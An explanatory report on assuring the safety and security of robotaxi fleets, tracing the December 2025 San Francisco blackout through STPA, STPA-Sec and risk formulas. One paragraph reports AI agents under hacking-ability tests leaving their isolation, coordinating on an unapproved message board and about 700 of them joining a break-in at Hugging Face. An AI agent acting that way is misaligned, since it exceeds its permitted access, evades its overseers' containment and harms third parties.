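# Security assurance for autonomous systems on which people, cities and ecosystems depend

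## What security assurance means for systems that others depend on

Security assurance is the branch of engineering that assesses whether the evidence justifies confidence that a system will withstand people who try to misuse, disrupt or damage it. For most products, this evidence matters mainly to the buyer. It matters to many more people when the product is a fleet of driverless taxis, a delivery drone, a crop sprayer or a self-steering cargo ship, because pedestrians, hospitals, neighbouring farms and rivers depend on what the machine does, and the people affected did not choose it.

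An autonomous system makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control, according to the definition adopted in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025). This includes machines that people still supervise or advise. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, speak of levels of automation instead, because "autonomy" could suggest a machine that changes its own goals, and they would keep such machines out of safety-related work in open surroundings. This report does not use the word in that sense. A robotaxi, for example, chooses its speed and path to the destination the passenger has chosen. Even this limited freedom makes it hard to be confident in a system. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, explains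 that people value these systems for coping with situations that nobody programmed in advance, and that this same ability makes their behaviour hard to predict.

### A robotaxi fleet in a city

A city robotaxi fleet can illustrate most of the argument. A cloud service assigns trips, the cars receive software updates over the air, and people at a distance provide remote assistance, answering a vehicle's questions without driving it. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the leading fleet in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and cites a report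 by the news site Semafor that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Waymo described how the assistance works in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published with competitors' replies. When the driving software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to a common pool, and an agent certified for that type of request reviews the scene and sends back advice. The software keeps driving throughout and may use or reject the advice. Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Tesla, by contrast, lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and limits them to 10 mph.

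Engineers often use "ecosystem" to mean cars, roads, signals, phone networks, suppliers and remote staff taken together. *Road ecosystems*, by the British safety consultancy Adelard, uses the word this way and counts a city brought to a standstill by its own malfunctioning fleet as a credible threat. The original, biological sense matters just as much for a sprayer, a ship or an underwater robot. The Environment Agency joined the rail, nuclear, maritime and aviation bodies at the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe. The two senses need separate names: the connected ecosystem of vehicles and services, and the natural ecosystem of living things. Harm can pass from one to the other, as when false position data puts a tanker on a reef. Harm to the natural ecosystem can also take longer to notice. Drivers see a blocked junction within minutes, but a machine that overdoses a field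 may poison a stream long before anyone takes a sample.

### Protection, and evidence of protection

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against harm that someone causes on purpose. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) offers the rule of thumb that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. The two overlap when an attacker can cause a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. In an example from University of York guidance, someone who feeds false data to the software that sets a vehicle's target speed could crash the vehicle, or could trigger its emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as when it is in the middle of a junction. Stopping there is dangerous even if the brake works as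 designed.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Dstl distinguishes it from a guarantee, which some engineers call "ensurance". Decision makers use assurance to judge how much confidence the evidence supports.

A company can easily protect a system without giving others good evidence that the protection works, as Waymo's letter shows. Waymo lists its defences for the remote link: encryption of all traffic, authentication at both ends, hardware-backed log-ins for agents, managed devices, badge-controlled rooms, and driving software that can refuse unsafe guidance. These are sensible measures, but the list is a set of claims, and a regulator who reads it still does not know whether each measure works. TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, provided some evidence in 2025 when it audited the assistance programme, spent several days at one site and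 confirmed that Waymo's practice follows an industry guideline. Waymo says the audit included cybersecurity, but its letter gives no findings on that part. Tesla cites a certificate under ISO 21434, the international standard for managing cybersecurity risk in road vehicles. The certificate is evidence about how Tesla works, and only indirect evidence about whether an intruder could get into a particular car.

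The companies kept other evidence private. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that no company told the senator how often its remote assistants step in. Waymo treated its request rates, incident logs, operating procedures and operator-to-vehicle ratios as trade secrets, though its letter gives both numbers needed to calculate the average ratio. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant, but Senator Markey's office (2026) thinks a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that claim. Waymo's protection may well be strong, but outsiders have little evidence that it is.

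A system can also have weak protection and excellent evidence. A small crop robot with an unencrypted radio, for example, might come with a thorough test report that documents this weakness and shows that the worst an intruder can do is stop the robot in its own field. That combination may be enough for such a robot.

An assurance level grades how rigorous the evidence for a security claim must be, not how strong the protection is, so a high level does not mean that a system is hard to hack. Dstl bases the required level on risk and exposure. For example, a system deployed in its thousands for years needs far more assurance than a handful used briefly. If a fault occurs in any one car once in a million days of service, it will occur about every 250 days in a fleet of 4,000 and about every 50 days in a fleet of 20,000. A flaw in software that all the cars share may surface no more often in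 the larger fleet, but it then affects 20,000 cars at once. Last year's evidence can therefore become too weak because the fleet has grown.

An assurance case is a document that sets out a structured argument linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A sound case includes attempts to prove the claim wrong. Dstl advises that people who find no evidence against their system probably have not looked hard enough. Burton and McDermid call the remaining doubt "assurance uncertainty". The argument may have gaps, the evidence may be weaker than it looks, and either may go out of date as the system and its surroundings change.

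### Which links leave time to step in

How much evidence to demand depends partly on how far a failure can spread before someone stops it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures occurred there. Three had happened before, and operators would have handled any of the four easily on its own. Together, the failures produced misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

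Perrow drew two distinctions from such cases. The first is between linear and complex interactions. When an assembly line stops, anyone can foresee the consequences. In a complex system, seemingly unrelated parts share a supply or a connection, feedback loops link them, and operators see their state only indirectly, so small failures can combine in ways that no designer anticipated. The second distinction is between tight and loose coupling. Coupling is tight when a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on his theory, lists the signs of tight coupling: the process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and the only slack or spares are those designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled,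 since it can always find another teacher or put off a decision. Where a system is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow expected what he called system accidents, in which small failures interact and then cascade.

The links in a robotaxi fleet fall at different places on that chart, as the table shows. The times are rough judgements based on how such a fleet works.

| Link | What follows a failure | Time to step in |
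|---|---|---|
| Sensors to brakes, inside one car | The car hits something or stops dead | Fractions of a second; only onboard software can act |
| One car to one remote agent | The car drives on, or finds a place to pull over | Seconds to minutes |
| Many cars to the same pool of agents | Requests queue while cars wait in the road | Minutes, and fewer as the queue grows |
| Update service to the whole fleet | Every car with the new version has the same fault | Days, if the operator releases in stages; perhaps none if it does not |
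| Stopped cars to city traffic | Blocked lanes delay buses and ambulances | Minutes at best |

The companies' replies are most reassuring for the second row. An individual car depends only loosely on its remote agents, and if it loses the connection it can drive on until it finds somewhere to pull over. The agents do not steer, so delay matters far less than it would if they did. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Its four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, can take over one another's work.

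Problems arise when the cars all need help at once. Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds"; the estimate here assumes 30 seconds of an agent's time. If 1,000 cars sent requests within the same minute, each of the 70 agents would face about 14 of them, and the last car would wait about seven minutes. The true wait could be shorter, since the software withdraws many questions itself, or longer, since not every agent is certified for every request. Either way, slack that is ample for one car is not enough for a thousand. San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 produced such a surge, when cars sought confirmation at dark traffic signals. The surge is a simple example of Perrow's interactive complexity, since a power failure in California caused a staffing problem in Michigan and the Philippines.

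Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo would respond to the outage by updating the software in every car. An update is the quickest way to repair a fleet, but it can spread a fault just as quickly. The operator can intervene only before the release or between its stages, so it has to plan time to do so.

Perrow concluded that some systems with great catastrophic potential, including the potential to contaminate "the land and living things on it", should be abandoned, cut back or completely redesigned. He doubted that added safeguards would be enough, because each one adds complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his two dimensions but reject his fatalism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooked the cheaper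 ones of removing the hazard, simplifying the system and decoupling its parts. Their example is air traffic control, which is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow himself cites air traffic as a system that became more loosely coupled over time, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Dulac and colleagues' argument is stronger for robotaxis, where an operator can stage its updates, divide its pool of agents and equip cars to manage without advice. But each of these measures costs money or slows the operation, and Perrow's observation that managers prefer tight, efficient, centralised designs still applies to whoever pays for them.

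### Accidents and adversaries

The one comfort Perrow found in the record is that catastrophes are rare, because so many conditions have to coincide. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but in each case the wind, the hour or the neighbourhood differed from Bhopal's. An attacker can plan for these conditions to coincide, for example by waiting for the right wind.

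Safety and security engineering have long been divided because they deal with different causes of failure. Safety engineers learned from accidents, whose frequencies can be estimated. If two independent brake circuits each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million. But if both circuits run the same flawed software, someone who finds the flaw can disable both, and the one-in-a-million figure doesn't predict whether anyone will try. Security engineers start with the attacker's intentions, skills and budget, because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. A speaker at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of operating-system developers, said that safety engineering seeks predictable behaviour under specified conditions, while security engineering defends against conditions that nobody has specified. From these different starting points,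 the two professions developed separate regulations, standards and cultures, as Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues describe in *Security-Informed Safety*.

The separation between safety and security seemed harmless while safety systems ran on purpose-built hardware with no outside connection, known as an air gap. In 2013, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud called this gap "often a myth" because safety systems now used commodity parts and standard networks. Their approach, security-informed safety, is to review an existing safety case claim by claim and find what changes when an attacker is present. The hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely each is to cause an accident may change.

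They worked this through for a simple device, such as a medical infusion pump, and the results also apply to a fleet. The case must include explicit assumptions about attackers. It also needs a claim about the future, because attackers improve while installed defences age. Whether the delivered device matches the one the evaluators examined used to be a question of quality control, but now it depends on whether anybody tampered with the device on the way. For a robotaxi, this question arises again with every update. The evidence itself may also be unreliable, since a compromised testing tool could omit what it found.

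British guidance took up the idea. Adelard wrote the technical text of PAS 11281:2018, a government-commissioned code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. The UK National Protective Security Authority's page *Security-informed safety* now states that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing unless it considers security. Practice has been slower to follow. *Security Informed Safety* (March 2025), from SCSC, a British club of safety specialists, noted how little guidance existed on structuring a joint argument. It builds on a framework in Johnson's *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), which keeps the two disciplines separate and has them exchange information at fixed points. That seems more realistic than merging them, because their demands can conflict, as when a security team wants to patch a flaw in a car immediately but a safety team wants to test the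 patched car first.

The movement's slogan, "if it's not secure, it's not safe", goes a little too far. A blog at Imperial College London records the objection that a system can contain insecure components and remain safe if its design confines what they can do. The objection is right, and Waymo relies on the same reasoning when it argues that a car can reject bad advice from a compromised desk. But showing that the confinement holds under deliberate attack requires a security argument. The defensible claim is that nobody can show that an insecure system is safe, even if it happens to be.

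The official who must decide whether a fleet may operate still has three things to find out. The first is how harm could spread from a single fault or intrusion through the fleet to the streets and living things around it. The second is how to assess that harm when an adversary may choose the time and place. The third is how much assurance to require before the first car goes out, and again before the fleet reaches twenty thousand cars.

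## Tracing how one fault becomes widespread harm

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a robotaxi fleet spreading the effects of a fault in another company's system. The electricity company, the fleet's operator and the city have each put an account on record. Together, these accounts let us trace the harm from a damaged substation panel to an ambulance stuck behind a driverless car, although they differ on important points.

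### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The trouble began weeks earlier in a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company. Crews replaced a circuit breaker that had failed a test but left a warped insulating panel with burn marks in place, according to SFist's *Report Reveals December PG&E Substation Fire Outages Caused by Multiple Issues* (2026). Exponent, the engineering firm PG&E hired to find the cause, reproduces photographs of the damage dated 2 November. Humid air and waterlogged ventilation filters also contributed. Exponent concluded that a combination of factors, rather than a single failure, caused the outage, according to KTVU's *PG&E*.

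PG&E detected the fire at 1:04 p.m. but did not tell the fire department until 2:30, according to ABC7 News' *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*. The city's log shows that firefighters set out at 2:18, so either someone else raised the alarm or one of the times is wrong. The outage peaked at about 4 p.m., when PG&E cut the power to make the building safe for firefighters, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. About 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city, lost electricity.

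The power outage also shut off traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution in its early days and that it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

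In its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, and the outage had peaked an hour before, but Waymo does not say whether either explains the timing. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent replied. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back. It had already recalled some at about 3 p.m. because the blackout had cut power to its own facilities.

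Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes software that keeps driving while it waits for advice, but according to the filing, cars at dark signals "wait until their requests are addressed" by an agent. A car that must wait is tightly coupled to its agents, and on 20 December hundreds of cars depended on the same agents.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, describes the effects on emergency services. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city messaged the robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. At 5:46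 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it, Mass Transit (2026) reported. At 5:53 a city dispatcher was still on hold.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers had little time to spare, because 911 calls were about 40% above the daily average and the fire department's calls for service were up 58%. The blackout increased the demand for emergency help, and the cars it stalled delayed that help.

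### How many cars, and for how long

California records a stoppage event when a driverless car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 such stops, or nearly two per car. At two minutes each, the stops would total 53 hours. The real total is higher, but only Waymo and its regulator can calculate it because Waymo keeps the durations confidential. In its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

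Waymo notes that the figure includes stops with ordinary causes, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behaviour. This caution is fair, especially as the company gives no figure for a normal Saturday. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to move the rest. SFMTA infers up to 64 manual retrievals from the percentage, and SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city's records show at least four.

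The city's own count is smaller. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency considers these numbers far too low because its staff were busy keeping services running and did not stop to write reports.

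Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The records mostly support him, but overload does not explain every problem. The first fire engine reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and firefighters had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Reports from the public peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending service stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get off it, and in a blackout this can mean crossing more dark junctions.

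### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police confirmed the stoppage, but reports that a cloud service failure caused it remain unconfirmed. China's authorities later froze new permits as a precaution, which does not establish the cause.

The cause of the Wuhan event is unconfirmed, so the event can be traced only backwards from its effect. A failed cloud service, a faulty update, a lost network connection or an expired security certificate could each stop a hundred cars at once, and each would need a different repair. If the cars stopped because they lost a server, they need a way to finish their trips without it. If an update was at fault, the operator needs to release updates in stages. An official who accepts the cloud explanation too early might demand a second data centre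 and leave the actual weakness unrepaired.

The San Francisco failure had an obvious external trigger and developed gradually over an evening. In both events, though, the safety of a stop depended on how many other cars were stopping, which a single car cannot detect. A robotaxi that stops because of uncertainty usually avoids a worse outcome, and the cars behind can go round it, but if dozens stop in the same district, there may be no way round.

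Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, makes a related criticism of SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. In it, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has argued for four years that the term needs a minimum standard for what counts. He thinks the San Francisco jams show why, because a car that pauses in a live lane until somebody answers may not have reached a minimal risk condition.

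### Why an attacker might want the same result

Neither event is known to have been an attack. An attacker could aim for the same outcome, though, and it would probably be easier than taking over the cars. Steering a robotaxi into a crowd would require defeating its driving software and its emergency braking, while stopping it requires only creating the conditions in which it is designed to stop. Encryption and secure log-ins do little to prevent this if those conditions are real, such as a traffic light without power or a phone network outage.

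The blackout happened on a Saturday before Christmas, but no earthquake or large fire struck the city that evening. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An attacker could stop many robotaxis at once during another emergency so that the stalled cars delay rescuers.

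### Finding the paths in advance with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such paths before they cause harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who co-wrote the reply to Perrow discussed earlier, developed it from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control as well as broken parts. The analyst treats the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give instructions and receive feedback. The analysis has four steps, and the blackout can illustrate each one.

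**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses that the people affected will not accept. For a robotaxi fleet these include:

- L1: someone dies or suffers an injury, including someone who is waiting for an ambulance.
- L2: property burns or breaks.
- L3: the city's buses, trams and emergency services cannot do their work.

Three hazards that can lead to these losses are enough here:

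- H1: a car comes too close to a person or an object.
- H2: a car stands where an emergency vehicle or a bus needs to pass.
- H3: more cars stand still in one district than the operator can clear in an acceptable time.

A safety analysis of the car alone would focus on H1. H2 and H3 appear only because the losses include harm to people who are outside the car and may never see it.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information each controller receives. In San Francisco, the driving software controls the car and receives sensor data. Remote agents see the software's requests and advise it. Waymo's operations managers can assign trips, suspend the service and send people to retrieve cars. Only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance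 workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The city can send a message to avoid an area, call the hotline or have a firefighter move the car. State regulators set conditions for the permit and receive data on stops.

Drawing this already shows that the city is responsible for the streets but has almost no information about the fleet. It does not receive data on the number, length or location of the stops, and its main way to reach the operator that night was a telephone queue.

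**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe: the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. A complete entry includes the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard, as in "A remote agent does not confirm that a car may cross while the car is blocking a junction that an ambulance needs (H2)."

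**Causal scenarios and requirements.** Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might behave that way. Often its picture of the situation is wrong or outdated, which is known in STPA as a flawed process model. For each scenario, the analyst writes a requirement that would prevent it or limit its effects. The table gives one example for each type of unsafe action. Its explanations are plausible readings of the public record, not findings of an investigation.

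| Unsafe control action | How it could come about | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given: no agent confirms the crossing while a car waits at a dark junction | Requests arrive faster than the agents can answer | After a set time without an answer, the car crosses as at a four-way stop, or turns off and parks |
| Given when it causes a hazard: the software holds the car still in front of a fire engine | The software treats standing still as safe everywhere | The car makes way for emergency vehicles without waiting for advice |
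| Too late: the operator sends someone to move a car after an ambulance has lost 40 minutes | The city's calls wait in a queue during a fleet-wide problem | The operator answers emergency calls within a stated time, even when many cars need help |
| Continued too long: the dispatch service goes on sending cars into the dark district | Managers see many separate requests and do not recognise a regional outage | New trips into a district stop automatically once requests there wait longer than a set limit |

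The limit in the last row should depend on waiting time, as a small calculation shows. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, as assumed earlier, they can answer 140 requests a minute for the entire national fleet. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. That 15% increase is enough to make the service fail, and a manager who watches the average number of requests could easily miss it.

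The timeline also allows a rough test of that requirement. An automatic rule that closed the district to new trips at 5:10 p.m., ten minutes after the surge began, would have taken effect 45 minutes before Waymo's actual suspension, and before the ambulance and the Grant Avenue fire units set out. Fewer cars would have been in their way. But cars already in the district would still have had to leave, and the rule would not have affected the car at the substation at 2:20. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which meets part of the requirement.

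Some requirements conflict. A car that crosses a dark junction without confirmation is less likely to block an ambulance, but it may be more likely to hit someone. STPA makes this conflict visible by linking one action to both H1 and H2, but it does not determine how long the car should wait. Deciding that requires data on how often agents correct the software at such junctions, which Waymo has not published.

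### What a list of components would miss

The more traditional approach is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list every component, how it can fail and what happens next. For the fleet, the list would include an entry such as "remote agent does not answer in time; car remains stopped; trip delayed". The effect on one car is minor, so engineers would probably rate its severity as low and give the entry little further attention.

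On 20 December most of the fleet's parts did roughly what their designers intended. The cars recognised the dark signals, asked for confirmation as a precaution and stood still until they received it. The agents answered requests in the order their system allowed. The harm came from how these behaviours combined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Unsafe at any AUC* as a basic lesson of systems safety. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because safety depends on how the components interact. They add that checking each part against its specification covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

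Multiplying component failure rates is misleading here, as it was for the two brake circuits with the same software. Suppose one request in 1,000 waits more than two minutes on an ordinary day. If the delays were independent, the chance that ten particular cars all wait that long would be 10 to the power of minus 30. But the ten cars share a queue, so once it is more than two minutes long, every new request waits that long.

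A good reliability engineer knows about common-cause failures and can add one to a component-based analysis. But the engineer first has to think of the shared queue, and a diagram of who depends on whom gives more reason to do so than a list of parts.

Software agents can share a failure just as vehicles can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The test's safety depended on the assumption that the agents could not communicate, and when that assumption failed, it failed for all of them. Testing one agent on its own could not have revealed how they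 would act together.

### What STPA leaves open

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. An analyst can use it to show that a surge of requests could strand the fleet, but not whether to expect this once a year or once a century. An official with a limited budget needs a rough idea of the likelihood, and has to get it from outage records, queue models, trials or expert judgement. These estimates are even less reliable for deliberate attacks.

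STPA also cannot prove that the list of scenarios is complete, because the list depends on the diagram and the people who draw it. An analyst working in early 2025 might have included the agents and the hotline but left out the electricity supply to Waymo's depots, and so failed to foresee the 3 p.m. recall. Kroll and colleagues identify limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk, since the real system can do more than they assume is possible. The worked example above was written with hindsight, so its close match with events is no evidence that the same team would have found those scenarios beforehand.

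Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This fits Kroll and colleagues' main argument that the risks behind many disasters were known in advance and organisations failed to act on them. Perrow puts more weight on combinations that nobody could foresee. The route from a damp substation to a busy hotline may have been hard to predict, but the city already knew that the hotline was unreliable in an emergency, and PG&E had photographs of the damaged panel.

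Waymo's confidence in its confirmation requests has a parallel in aviation. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a flight-control subsystem for the 737 MAX-8 was acceptable because a similar one had performed well in a military tanker. The new aircraft differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed. The consequences in San Francisco were far milder, but the reasoning was similar. The requests had worked in small outages with a small fleet, which was weak evidence that they would work when a third of the city lost power with 829 cars in the area.

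Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rule-making. The city wants permit holders to write emergency plans, test them with public agencies and update them as their fleets grow. STPA supports the city's proposal because two of the controllers in the diagram belong to the city, and Waymo cannot test their side alone. The need may be greater for future vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that firefighters could not drive such a car away if it stalled and would have to wait for a tow truck.

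### Adding an adversary

William Young and Leveson extended the method to security in 2013, under the name STPA-Sec. The analyst keeps the same losses, hazards and control structure, but the causal scenarios now include the possibility that someone might produce the unsafe action on purpose. The analyst does not start with a list of known attacks, which soon goes out of date, and can focus on the instructions and feedback that would do the most harm if corrupted.

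A surge of genuine requests caused the missing confirmation on 20 December. An adversary could cause the same failure by flooding the agents with false requests, interrupting the mobile network or shutting the agents out of their own system. The effect on the street is the same in each case, so a car that can clear a junction without an answer is protected against all of them. The main attraction of this approach is that one design change can deal with both accidents and attacks, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

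Safety requirements can also create new opportunities for attack. The automatic rule that closes a district when requests pile up would help in a blackout, but it would also let anyone who can generate enough false requests shut down the service there. The rule is acceptable only if the closed state is harmless, with cars finishing their trips and parking out of traffic. If they stop where they are, an attacker could use the rule to block the streets. The city's messages to avoid an area need the same scrutiny, because a forged message could crowd cars from one street into another.

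STPA-Sec has the same gaps as STPA. It can show that flooding the agents would be damaging, but it does not estimate the skill, access or money needed to flood them.

### A formula for people and organisations

The blackout involved overloaded staff and poor communication as much as technology, so it seems reasonable to include those factors when calculating risk. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed textbooks, standards and recent research on risk evaluation for both traditional and AI-enabled systems. They found no risk formula with an explicit term for socio-technical attributes, meaning the way people, technology and organisations work together. They note that STPA helps identify such risks but offers no formula for evaluating them.

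Their starting point is the definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave in 1981. Risk is a set of triplets, each with a scenario *s*, its likelihood *f* and its consequences *c*:

R = {⟨s, f, c⟩}

Flehmig and colleagues put a new variable in front, called socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. The analyst derives STA from three scores. The technical score covers factors such as how openly the system communicates its limits, the human score covers the operators' competence and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

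In the case study, ships take on liquid hydrogen while an AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. An analyst using a conventional method would usually conclude that the extra components reduce risk overall, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. The analyst would easily overlook whether the operators understand the new equipment and whether the organisation has trained them to use it. STA gives the analyst a place to record both.

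The problem is real, but the proposed term has serious weaknesses. The review's negative finding is narrower than it sounds, because the nuclear industry has long practised human reliability analysis, which multiplies the probability of an operator's error by factors for stress, training, procedures and available time. This method accounts for people and organisations within the likelihood of a scenario rather than through a separate multiplier. If an analyst has already estimated likelihoods for a poorly trained team, multiplying by STA counts the poor training twice.

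The paper also gives no formula for combining the three scores. Suppose the technical and human scores are both 0.8 and the organisational score is 1.5. Their average gives an STA of about 1.03, a 3% increase in risk. Using the worst score gives 1.5, a 50% increase. Multiplying the scores gives 0.96, which the rule about all three scores excludes. Choosing between the average and the worst score could decide whether a system is approved, but the paper offers no data to guide that choice. Flehmig and colleagues also say that the multiplication sign applied to the set of triplets "indicates interaction", which leaves unclear whether STA changes the likelihood, the consequences or both.

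The upper limit of 2 is the greatest difficulty for a fleet. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 waits too long on an ordinary day and one in two does during a surge, a 500-fold increase. The worst possible STA would only double the ordinary-day probability, to one in 500. A single multiplier for the whole system cannot represent a dependence that is harmless on most days but overwhelming on a few.

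Kaplan and Garrick's original formula can deal with this if the analyst gives the surge its own triplet: a regional blackout with the agents overloaded, its estimated frequency, and the harm when many cars stop at once. STPA supplies the scenario, and outage records and queue models supply at least a rough frequency. The three STA scores may still be a useful checklist for estimating those figures, particularly for questions that engineers tend to skip, such as who answers the hotline. But no evidence so far supports using STA as a multiplier. It was tested on one qualitative case in which the AI advised human operators, whereas in a robotaxi fleet one team of humans advises the AI in thousands of cars.

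## Judging what an attacker could do

An official can look up how often large power cuts strike a city, but no comparable record exists for attacks on robotaxi fleets. Estimating a rate from past attacks would also be unreliable, because attackers choose their targets and do not attack at a steady rate. Suppose ten operators each ran an update service for a year and nobody broke in. A statistician who assumed a steady rate could say with 95% confidence that each operator should expect fewer than 0.3 break-ins a year. But one newly published flaw can expose all ten on the same afternoon, and an operator that protects its servers well may only push the attacker towards a supplier. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), the PAS 11281 code of practice mentioned earlier, warns that the usual safety techniques for estimating frequency may be inadequate for security and that analysts may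 need a qualitative approach instead.

Analysts rate the feasibility of an attack by how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The rating does not predict whether anyone will try the attack, but it is still useful, because an attack that a competent mechanic could carry out in a day deserves attention even if it has never happened.

### Threat analysis for an update service

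The usual method for road vehicles is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which is set out in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021). Carmakers rely on it to meet UN Regulation No. 155. The standard fixes the steps, but Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) that it leaves companies to decide how to carry them out. An imaginary operator of 1,000 identical robotaxis, which all receive software over the air, can illustrate the steps.

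The analyst first lists the assets and which property of each needs protection: confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the update service, the assets include the software package, any secret that the cars use to check a package's origin, and the check itself.

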